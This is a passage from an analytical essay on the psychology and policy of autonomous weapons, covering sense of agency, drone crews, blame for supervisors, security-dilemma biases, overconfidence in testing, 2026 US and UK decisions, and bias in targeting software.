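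Automation can weaken the sense of agency in other tasks. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had participants supervise a simulated aircraft and change its course to avoid other aircraft. The autopilot did more of the work at each of four levels of automation, and participants' time estimates rose with each level, according to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*.

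This does not necessarily show a bias. Someone who lets an autopilot choose the course has done less, so she may be right to feel less like the author of the result. The commanders in the shock experiments are better evidence of a distorted feeling, because the agents always obeyed, which gave the commanders as much control over the shocks as someone pressing the key. Time estimates may also be a poor measure of the sense of agency when people work with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that the estimates tracked it in pairs of people but not when a person worked with a computer.

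#### Cadets and privates

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran a similar shock experiment with military personnel. Civilian students had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Junior cadets showed no significant difference, because their sense of agency was weaker than the civilians' even when they chose freely. In a second study, privates and another group of junior cadets also showed no difference, but senior cadets resembled the civilians.

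One explanation is that living under orders reduces the sense of agency and officer training restores it. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show that training caused the difference. If the explanation is right, a private who supervises an autonomous weapon may feel less responsible for its attacks than an officer would, even when both are free to stop them. But the participants gave shocks to a consenting partner sitting in front of them, which is very different from supervising a weapon.

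### What drone crews see

Drone crews are a useful test of the claim about distance because they can kill people from thousands of kilometres away. Petras and colleagues cite an Air Force study in which 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12 to 17 per cent among veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The gap fits the idea that distance protects people from the emotional effects of killing. But drone crews are also in no danger of being shot, which alone could explain the gap, and some of the operators may never have taken part in a strike.

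Some crew members have found remote killing deeply distressing. In 2015, four former American drone operators published an open letter condemning a military culture "callous to the death of children and other innocents". The website Intimacies of Remote Warfare discusses the letter and the psychological disorders the operators described. A pilot quoted in Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018) rejected the idea that crews have a "Play Station mentality" and said that once he was in the seat, he felt he was in the aircraft. Five people cannot represent all drone crews, but their accounts show that operators can feel close to the killing even when they are physically far away.

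Watching the target probably explains much of this. A crew may follow a man for days and see him eat with his family before attacking him. Katz and colleagues suggest that such surveillance can change how operators view an enemy, as they become aware of his relationships and routines. An artillery crew 20 kilometres from its target is much closer but sees none of this. Physical distance is therefore a poor measure of how remote a killing feels. This fits the finding that students killed about as many ladybirds whether they thought the machine was down the corridor or across the country.

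However, an operator who has nightmares about a strike may have fired as readily as someone who felt nothing. The evidence from drone crews counts against the claim that distance makes killing painless for the operator, but it does not show whether distance makes people more willing to kill.

### When nobody watches the target

A remote pilot watches the target and decides when to fire. With a fully autonomous weapon, the operator may do neither. Someone who launches a Harpy, which finds and attacks radars on its own, may never learn who was operating the radar it hits. She might suffer less than a drone pilot because she has seen nothing, but she would also lack the knowledge that might have led her to hold back.

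Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons because of this loss. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, so a soldier can spare someone she could lawfully kill. A drone pilot might see an enemy soldier carrying a toy home and decide to leave him alone. An autonomous weapon would attack him if he matched its target profile. Like the argument from dignity, the objection applies even to a weapon that obeys the law better than people do. Its practical importance depends on how often crews spare lawful targets.

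A person supervising an autonomous weapon may not see what a drone pilot sees. The supervisor of a missile battery watches symbols on a screen, and may have several screens to monitor. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist quoted in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, argues that such work turns killing into "a form of workflow management".

None of the experiments recreates this situation. The remote students in both ladybird studies could see and hear the machine, and they decided when to stop. In a closer test, another group would set the number of insects in advance and leave before the machine started. If this group chose to kill more insects than the students watching by video did, that would be some evidence that not watching makes people more willing to kill.

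### The moral crumple zone

People who feel little responsibility for an attack may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside in a crash, blaming this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. According to Cummings, complex displays overwhelmed the controllers with confusing information during the accident.

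The supervisor of an autonomous weapon could easily end up in this position. If a missile battery shoots down an airliner after giving her eight seconds to veto the shot, the record will show that a person could have stopped it, but may not show that she had no way to identify the aircraft in that time. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, although the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

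The operator does not always take the blame, though. Central Command, for example, found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown. People sometimes blame the machine as well. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The group was small and unusual, and the interviews were not about weapons, so they are a poor guide to how a military inquiry or the public would divide blame among an operator, her commander and the machine.

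Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, proposes treating responsibility for these weapons as collective. This could stop an inquiry from putting all the blame on the last person in the chain. It could also make the problem worse if designers, commanders and supervisors each conclude that the responsibility is mostly someone else's. To avoid this, an armed force would have to specify what each is accountable for.

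### Whether expected blame makes supervisors careful

Someone who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check the machine. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. But in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect.

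The effect of blame probably depends on which mistakes people expect to be blamed for. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is right, *W* the blame for following it when it is wrong, and *R* the blame for overriding it when it is right. By the same reasoning as for the missile battery's firing threshold, a supervisor who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the machine when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

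Suppose an operator wants to minimise the blame she can expect, whether for following a machine's wrong targeting recommendation or for overriding a correct one. If both mistakes bring equal blame, she follows the machine whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If overriding a correct recommendation brings four times as much blame as following a wrong one, she follows the machine whenever it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. She might then approve a target that she thinks is probably civilian, because the system's recommendation is easier to defend than her own doubts. If following a wrong recommendation brings four times as much blame as overriding a correct one, she follows the machine only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, and may reject many correct recommendations.

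She complies to protect herself, not because she overestimates the machine's accuracy, so training her to judge it better would make little difference. An observer could still mistake her compliance for automation bias. A reprimand or a lost promotion may be enough to influence her, whether or not a court could convict her.

Blame cannot make a supervisor more careful if she has no means of checking the system. Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that operators may be unable to monitor or override a system that automates too many functions. If she expects to be punished after any disaster, whatever she does, she has little reason to make an extra effort.

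Commanders and officials usually have more time than the supervisor, and they decide how much time she gets. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and warns against treating a machine's output as "moral insulation". If officials expected to be held accountable for giving a supervisor eight seconds, they would have a reason to find out beforehand what she could check in that time.

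## Fear of rivals and overconfidence in decisions to build and field these weapons

Officials usually have months to decide whether to build an autonomous weapon, while a missile crew may have seconds to act. But the officials must predict what a rival state will do and how the weapon will perform in a war that has not started. They may overestimate the rival's hostility out of fear and the weapon's performance out of overconfidence.

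### The security dilemma

When a state arms itself for protection, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm themselves in response, which can leave everyone more heavily armed and no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that it is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

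Many autonomous weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Interceptor missiles around an air base are fairly easy to recognise as defensive, but a fleet of armed drones could defend a border or attack across it. Autonomy is also hard to verify, because software may determine whether a drone waits for a pilot's approval. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical in a satellite photograph, so a state that keeps people in control cannot easily prove it.

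Two governments that reason without bias can still end up in an arms race if neither can see what the other intends. Jervis argued that misperception makes matters worse. Leaders who know their own weapons are defensive tend to assume the rival knows it too, so when the rival arms in response, they take it as a sign of aggression.

During the Korean War, for example, American-led United Nations forces advanced in 1950 towards the Yalu River, on China's border. China had warned that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed into North Korea, and it sent almost 800,000 soldiers. Yet Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the Chinese could not have doubted the force's peaceful intentions.

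### Why hawkish advice may sound better than it is

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon use Acheson's remark to illustrate their theory that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered push leaders towards suspicion and aggression. If a leader hears from a hawk and a dove, the hawk's arguments will tend to seem stronger than they are.

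One of these biases is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they thought the essays reflected the writers' real opinions. In interviews, political activists in five Middle Eastern countries made a similar error. They explained an adversary's hostile acts by its character and its friendly acts by circumstances.

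An official who reasons like this will find a rival threatening whatever it does. The official will see aggression if the rival fields an autonomous drone, and will take an offer to limit such drones as a sign that the rival's own programme is in trouble. Having months to think may not help. In another experiment, participants who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of those players.

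Worst-case inference can come from a bias called pseudo-certainty, in which people treat an outcome as certain although it depends on something that may never happen. An official may ask whether her country would want autonomous weapons if war broke out. The answer is probably yes, but the question ignores how likely the war is and whether building the weapons would make it more likely. The full calculation is

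*P*(defeat) = *P*(war) × *P*(defeat | war).

If autonomous weapons reduced the chance of losing a war from 50 to 30 per cent, but the resulting arms race raised the chance of war from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall chance of defeat would rise from 5 to 6 per cent. An official who looked only at the lower chance of losing a war would think the weapons had made her country safer.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's 1970s debate over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The territory would certainly have been useful in another war, but returning it made war less likely. They take the decades of peace that followed as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong.

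Biases can also make it harder for states to agree on weapons limits. Because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, a state's leaders will tend to mind a 10 per cent cut in their own arsenal more than they welcome the same cut in their rival's. An equal limit on autonomous drones could therefore seem unfair to both sides.

The theory has weaknesses, some of which Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge. Most of their evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with conflict, and they say nobody can prove that a bias was at fault in any single decision. Suspicion of a rival may also be correct, and they point out that more politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character. Their claim that almost all the biases favor hawkish choices also looks too strong, because one effect they describe, a preference for the status quo, could just as easily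 make a leader reluctant to start a war or to field an untried weapon.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States badly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. In August 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had even fewer, and the United States was ahead.

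Worst-case inference probably contributed, since the 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce and was easy to read as a forecast of what it would produce. But the missile gap is better evidence of a wrong estimate than of a cognitive bias. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles to make them seem more numerous, which could have fooled even a rational analyst. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made higher estimates than the Army and Navy did, and an official who exaggerates to win a budget may not believe his own figures.

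### How a mistaken estimate can reverse the choice

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build an autonomous attack drone without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State builds** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to refrain, and the worst is to refrain while the rival builds. If *q* is the probability that the rival builds, the expected values are

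refrain: 4 × (1 − *q*)

build: 3 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 3 − *q*.

Refraining is better when 4 − 4*q* > 3 − *q*, which means that *q* must be below one third.

If the true probability is 20 per cent, refraining is worth 3.2 and building 2.8, so the state should refrain. But if its officials misjudge the probability as 40 per cent, they will value refraining at 2.4 and building at 2.6, and will build. Once the rival finds out, it should build too, because it would get 2 by building and 0 by refraining. Both states end up with 2 instead of 4, and the officials who feared the rival will think events have proved them right.

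An official who plans for the worst case compares the worst result of refraining, 0, with the worst result of building, 2. She doesn't need to estimate how likely the rival is to build, and she builds even if that chance is only 1 per cent.

#### Building without any bias

A small change to the payoffs can make building rational even for a state with perfect estimates. If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the drone would give a decisive advantage, the expected value of building becomes 5 − 3*q*. This is 1 + *q* more than the expected value of refraining, so building is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states build although both would prefer that neither did.

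Alternatively, suppose building alone is still worth 3, but being the only state without the drone means losing a war and is worth −7. Refraining is then the better choice only if *q* is below 10 per cent. A state that correctly estimates *q* at 20 per cent should build.

An observer who knows only that a state has built an autonomous drone cannot tell whether its officials misjudged a rival, wanted an advantage or were unwilling to risk being caught without such a weapon. Public speeches don't help much, because officials who want an advantage have good reason to say they are afraid.

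Officials' private estimates would be better evidence. If officials gave many rival programmes a 40 per cent chance of producing a weapon and only 20 per cent of those programmes did, the officials were biased. They are probably also misreading a rival if they raise their estimate on evidence that it is arming but never lower it on equally clear evidence that it is cutting back.

Another test would be to offer a state mutual restraint with reliable inspections. With the payoffs in the table, the state should accept, because inspections that bring *q* close to zero make refraining the better choice. If building alone is worth 5, the state would still want to cheat, and only a penalty could keep it to the agreement. The test is hard to run for autonomous weapons because inspectors would have to check software that a state could change after they left.

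### Overconfidence before and after fielding

Officials also have to predict how well their own weapons will work. Most people are too optimistic about their own prospects. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which people starting small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, but only about a third of such businesses succeed. Expertise may not help. In another study, professional financial analysts were as overconfident in their own field as students were.

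Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested whether overconfident people are more aggressive. Before playing a war game, participants ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players generally expected to do better than they did, and those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident. The effect was statistically significant only for men, and the players were members of the public in a laboratory. The experiment didn't vary confidence, so it can't show that overconfidence caused the attacks.

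#### Taking tests as proof

A weapon that performs perfectly in tests can seem safer than the tests show. A battery that would fire at 3 per cent of harmless aircraft has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 clean tests cannot confidently rule out that error rate. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the Iraq war of 2003, when Patriot batteries were also deployed. If the batteries had assessed every flight once, a 3 per cent error rate would have meant more than 1,200 mistaken decisions to fire. It takes about 30,000 clean tests to leave the same 5 per cent chance of missing an error rate of one in 10,000.

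Even that many tests would be reassuring only if the test conditions resembled those of the war. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in a 2026 paper on military AI that differences in conditions are a particular problem for machine learning, in which software learns its rules from examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, and it can give wrong answers with no indication that they are unreliable. The paper argues for legislation and reports no tests of its own, but the weakness it describes is well known. An enemy will also try to create conditions that the testers did not anticipate.

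The Patriot's record shows that people can misjudge a weapon even after using it in combat. During the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, reported in 1992 that only about 9 per cent of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. Other shots may also have succeeded, but the evidence was poor and came nowhere near supporting 41 out of 42. Hawley found that this apparent success helped create the Army's unquestioning trust in the system before 2003.

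The Army already knew from its own tests that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, so better tests alone would not have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. Overconfidence can therefore affect how officials interpret bad test results as well as good ones, though a shortage of time or money could also lead them to field a weapon with a known flaw.

#### Counting on supervisors

Officials who know that a weapon makes mistakes may still approve it because they expect a person to catch them. If they assume that supervisors will stop nine out of ten wrong attacks, but supervisors stop only five in combat, then five times as many wrong attacks go ahead as the officials expected. ARI argues that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because people have too little time and trust the machine too much. The experiments on automation bias don't support a word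 as strong as "collapses," because their results varied so much with the task. But that variation is also a reason to measure how many wrong attacks supervisors stop instead of assuming a figure like nine in ten.

#### When force looks cheap

Autonomous weapons can keep soldiers out of danger, and a government that expects few casualties may be readier to use force. For example, two states might be able to settle a dispute by dividing something worth 100 between them. Each compares its share with what it expects from a war, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus the losses it expects from fighting.

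If autonomous weapons reduce the expected losses from war, they make a modest amount of overconfidence more dangerous. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over it. At least one must be overconfident, because their chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If each expects to lose 30 in the fighting, it expects a net gain of 40 from war, so both do better with an even split of 50. If autonomous weapons reduce the expected losses to 10, each expects to gain 60, and no division can give both sides that much. In general, a peaceful division becomes impossible when each side puts its chance of winning above 80 per cent if expected losses are 30, or above 60 per cent if they are 10.

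Officials show bias when they underestimate the losses a war will bring, perhaps because they picture the first week of drone strikes and forget that the enemy will retaliate. They may also assume, without good evidence, that precise weapons will spare civilians on the other side. Wanting to protect one's own troops is not a bias, nor is correctly forecasting low losses.

### What moves public opinion

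In two survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons depended on the circumstances. People became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Neither change shows a bias, because a rival's weapons and soldiers' lives are good reasons to reconsider. Showing bias would require evidence that people overestimate the threat from rivals or the protection the weapons give troops.

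Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more science fiction films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Such films may lead viewers to overestimate the chance of a robot uprising, a bias that would favour restraint. But people who already dislike these weapons may also have different tastes in films, so the correlation does not show that the films change anyone's opinion.

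A poll from February 2026 found that most Americans were wary of these weapons but reluctant to give up work on them. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the results:

| Response | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
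| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 16% | 35% |
| Research them but do not deploy them | 49% | 54% | 44% |

Another 13 per cent opposed even research. When a question mentioned the need to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it, 71 per cent agreed that the United States should research and develop the weapons even if it never deployed them. Earlier, 70 per cent had supported research with or without deployment, so the poll gives little sign that mentioning enemies increased support. It was not an experiment, though, and respondents answered during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military AI. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so their views may not have been firm.

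Research without deployment can be a sensible hedge. In the two-state example, suppose a state that has done the research can catch up quickly, so being the only one without the drone is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Refraining is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival builds is below two thirds, up from one third. The state can overestimate that chance considerably and still make the right choice. However, the rival may doubt that the state will stop at research, and may start building in response.

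### American decisions in 2026

In January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. Autonomous weapons are only part of the strategy, which covers everything from office software to battle management. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to measure how fast they deploy AI and to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where they must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

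Hegseth's stated reason is competition. He argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not always do what people intend. He could be right. If a rival is close behind and a slow start would be disastrous, moving fast is the better choice, and no bias is needed to explain the decision. But the memo's public text contains no estimate of either risk, and outsiders cannot read its classified annexes. Kahneman and Renshon's theory would predict that a leader in a contest overrates the danger of falling behind, but a leader who assessed a dangerous rival accurately could write the same memo.

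The strategy's treatment of testing is a more specific worry. If officials drop tests that would have exposed a weakness, they lose evidence that could have corrected their overconfidence. Some test rules may be slow and useless, however, and the strategy also calls for continuous field experiments and measures of how well the systems work.

In April, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine cited the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons American forces "may" need completely autonomous systems, NDTV reported. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official said its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Here the fear of rivals supports preparing for a possible need, which takes much less evidence to justify than fielding a weapon now.

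On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his main reason, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He also wants large numbers of cheap weapons alongside a few expensive ones, and pointed to Ukraine as a lesson in rapid adaptation. According to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, the Pentagon hopes to launch the command by October 2027 but needs congressional approval. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service will also set up its own component.

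Project Agincourt, a preparatory effort, will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, to decide which ones to expand. Combat is a more demanding test than a firing range because the enemy is real, but its results can still mislead, as they did with the Patriot in 1991. A unit can usually tell whether a drone hit something but may never find out whether the people killed were soldiers, so combat records may be much more reliable for counting successes than for counting wrongful attacks.

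Slow procurement is a real problem, and people can want to fix it without having an exaggerated fear of rivals. The Pentagon's new command, Autowarcom, could still contribute to an arms race if rivals see it as a sign of hostile intent. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) notes that security experts in both China and the United States have called for agreed limits on military AI.

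### The British debate about removing the human

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought they were outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In late May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not operate under the same constraints. He saw no conflict with existing policy, according to a summary of the interview in the Greek business publication Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

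Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a British defence official making the same argument more bluntly: "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." This may be right about Russia, but it doesn't follow that Britain should drop the requirement. A rival's lack of restraint matters if human approval would make British weapons too slow or leave them useless under jamming. In roles where approval has little effect on performance, Britain gains little by copying the rival. To justify the change, officials would need to show how often requiring human approval would lose an engagement and how often it would prevent a mistaken attack.

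Ministers have given other reasons too. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to personnel and help forces operate where an enemy contests or blocks access. He also said that people must remain responsible for the use of force, and that Britain supports the UN's work on a new instrument. A government driven by worst-case thinking would be less likely to support such talks, though joining them commits a government to very little.

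British spending is also rising. The country's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030 (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Cole and Wilkinson warn that rapid investment without mandatory testing may undermine the security it is meant to provide. The Ministry of Defence has also hired 26 companies to develop targeting software for its Asgard programme, part of a plan to make the armed forces ten times as lethal within a decade (Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*). The tenfold goal could encourage overconfidence, since officials who have to meet it have little incentive to look for reasons why a system might fail.

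### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia are already at war, so neither has to guess whether the other is hostile. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find and attack types of military target that people have chosen beforehand, and according to TecnoAndroid it can do so without human confirmation. Semafor notes that the practical reason for this autonomy is that Russian jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. A commander who uses such drones because her others keep losing contact is responding to a measurable problem, and there is no need to assume that fear has distorted her judgement.

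She could still be overconfident about where the drones will go. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid gives Russian electronic interference as a possible explanation. If that is right, autonomy can fail under the same jamming that makes it attractive, and users who had seen a drone do well in tests without interference would have had little warning.

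Russia's use of the weapons is harder to judge because its reasons are less clear. Cole and Wilkinson cite a New York Times report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The report supports the British claim that an adversary will use such weapons without a person choosing each target. It doesn't show whether Russian commanders overestimated the drone's ability to tell civilians from soldiers or knew the risk and accepted it. Investigators would need the commanders' own forecasts of civilian deaths to determine which.

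## Whether machines would judge with less bias than people

A fully autonomous drone, like the one Russia reportedly used in Ukraine, cannot panic or want revenge. Soldiers can, and some defenders of autonomous weapons see this as a reason to build them. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that such weapons "can be designed without emotions that cloud their judgment", a line that Heller cites in making his own case. The argument runs:

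1. Soldiers misjudge whom they may attack because of fear, anger, tiredness and haste.
2. Software has none of these states.
3. Software can, or soon will, identify lawful targets at least as accurately as soldiers do.
4. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce unlawful killing.

The conclusion also depends on how often armed forces use the weapons. If autonomous weapons halved the share of attacks that wrongly kill civilians, but commanders launched three times as many attacks, the number of wrongful attacks would rise by half. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war.

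### How soldiers misjudge under stress

There is good evidence that stress distorts decisions to shoot. In an experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, which Heller cites, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were holding a gun or surrendering. When the researchers made the officers anxious, the rate of wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent, and the officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. H.R. Lieberman and colleagues put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse. The men's vigilance, reasoning and memory declined more than they would have if the men had been drunk.

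Tired soldiers may also be more willing to obey a bad order. Rolf Larsen found that 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is unclear how many would have obeyed anyway. Most of this research used simulations, and Heller chose the studies to support his case. Still, the errors he cites were not limited to unusually bad soldiers.

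Some errors don't require strong emotion. Perrin, Barnett and Walrath tested trained officers in a realistic simulation of a warship's air defences. The officers ignored base rates and the reliability of their sources, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians. According to Peter Margulies, whom Heller cites, the forces had assumed the building was a Taliban base and thought its arches confirmed this, because a Taliban base nearby had similar ones. Arches are common in the region, so they didn't help identify the building.

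Mistaken identity causes much of the harm to civilians in war. Heller cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that it caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Larry Lewis's estimate that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A weapon that identified people more accurately could save many lives. It might do less to reduce unlawful killing, because a commander who makes every feasible check and still misidentifies a target may not have broken the law.

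### How human judgement gets into the software

A machine's lack of fear could be an advantage. A soldier at a checkpoint may feel she has to shoot at an approaching car before it gets close enough to kill her. A robot could wait until it had a clear view of the driver, since losing the robot would cost only money. Heller expects autonomous weapons to hold their fire longer than people for this reason. But the robot will wait only if the people who set its firing rule want it to, and a commander with troops behind the robot might have it shoot just as early as the soldier would.

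Software without emotions can still reproduce the mistakes of the people who made it. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) distinguishes between bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical choices, and bias that emerges when people use a system. The paper is about decision-support systems, but an autonomous weapon trained on the same data could have the same faults.

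#### Who labels the examples

Software that learns from examples usually needs people to label them. Analysts might go through old drone footage and mark each person as a combatant or a civilian, and the software would find patterns that reproduce their labels. If the analysts assumed that every man near a certain kind of compound was a combatant, the software would learn to flag men near such compounds as combatants.

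Wrong labels also make tests misleading. Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 people in the test footage as combatants, but 300 of them were civilians. A program that flags exactly those 1,000 will get a perfect score, even though three in ten of the people it flags are civilians. Exposing the problem requires finding out independently who those people were, because more tests on the same footage will not reveal it.

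An experiment by Fleming, Bandy and Kimble, also cited by Heller, suggests one way the labels could be biased. In this variant of the shooter task, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. People who label footage have longer to look, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes, but extra time helps less if the footage is too blurred to show what someone is holding.

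#### Which features stand for "combatant"

No sensor can measure directly whether someone is a fighter, so developers use proxies, which are measurable features that tend to go with being one. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how common proxies could go wrong:

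| What the software treats as a sign | Who or what else could match it |
|---|---|
| Men carrying weapons in a group | Hunters, or guests firing into the air at a celebration |
| Use of a prepaid phone | Civilians in places where prepaid phones are common |
| Shouting, or no response to a challenge | People with sensory or intellectual disabilities |
| People gathering around a building | Worshippers following a local custom |
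| Not raising both arms | Someone surrendering with a different gesture |

Phone contacts are also a weak proxy for identifying fighters, since a fighter calls his mother and his doctor too. Age and sex are even cruder proxies. A SIPRI background paper (2024) gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. It cites research on American drone warfare, including an earlier article by Heller on "signature strikes", which target people for their behaviour when their identities are unknown.

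Some object that programmers are biased too. Heller replies that they make their decisions in "cooler moments" before a battle, when they have time to reason and consult. This is a good answer to worries about fear and haste, but a much weaker one to worries about stereotypes and mistaken assumptions, which people can hold for years. The Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them, and people could make that mistake without being under fire. A planner who took arches as a sign of the Taliban could likewise put them in a target profile well before any battle.

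#### Bias that grows with use

Bode and Bhila also describe a feedback loop. Suppose a system often flags men from one neighbourhood, and staff record them as threats without checking. If developers then retrain the system on those records, it will treat them as further evidence against the neighbourhood and flag more of its men. Bode and Bhila add that people can pick up a bias from an AI system and still show it after they stop using the system.

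### How much researchers have measured

Researchers have explained how these errors could arise but have published very little on how often they occur in weapons. For its report, SIPRI reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, but it did not test a fielded system. These methods are a reasonable way to identify risks, but they cannot show how large those risks are.

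Bode and Bhila mention that image-recognition systems misidentify people with darker skin more often, but they do not tie this finding to any military system. A drone that uses a thermal camera from two kilometres away may not register skin colour. It could still make more mistakes about people with an unfamiliar build, gait or style of dress, but we cannot estimate how many from civilian figures.

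In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical fixes will not be enough. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) expect bias to show up in more complex and subtle ways than policy debates suggest. If they are right, an armed force that compared error rates only for men and women could miss, for example, a fault that affects only men who use crutches.

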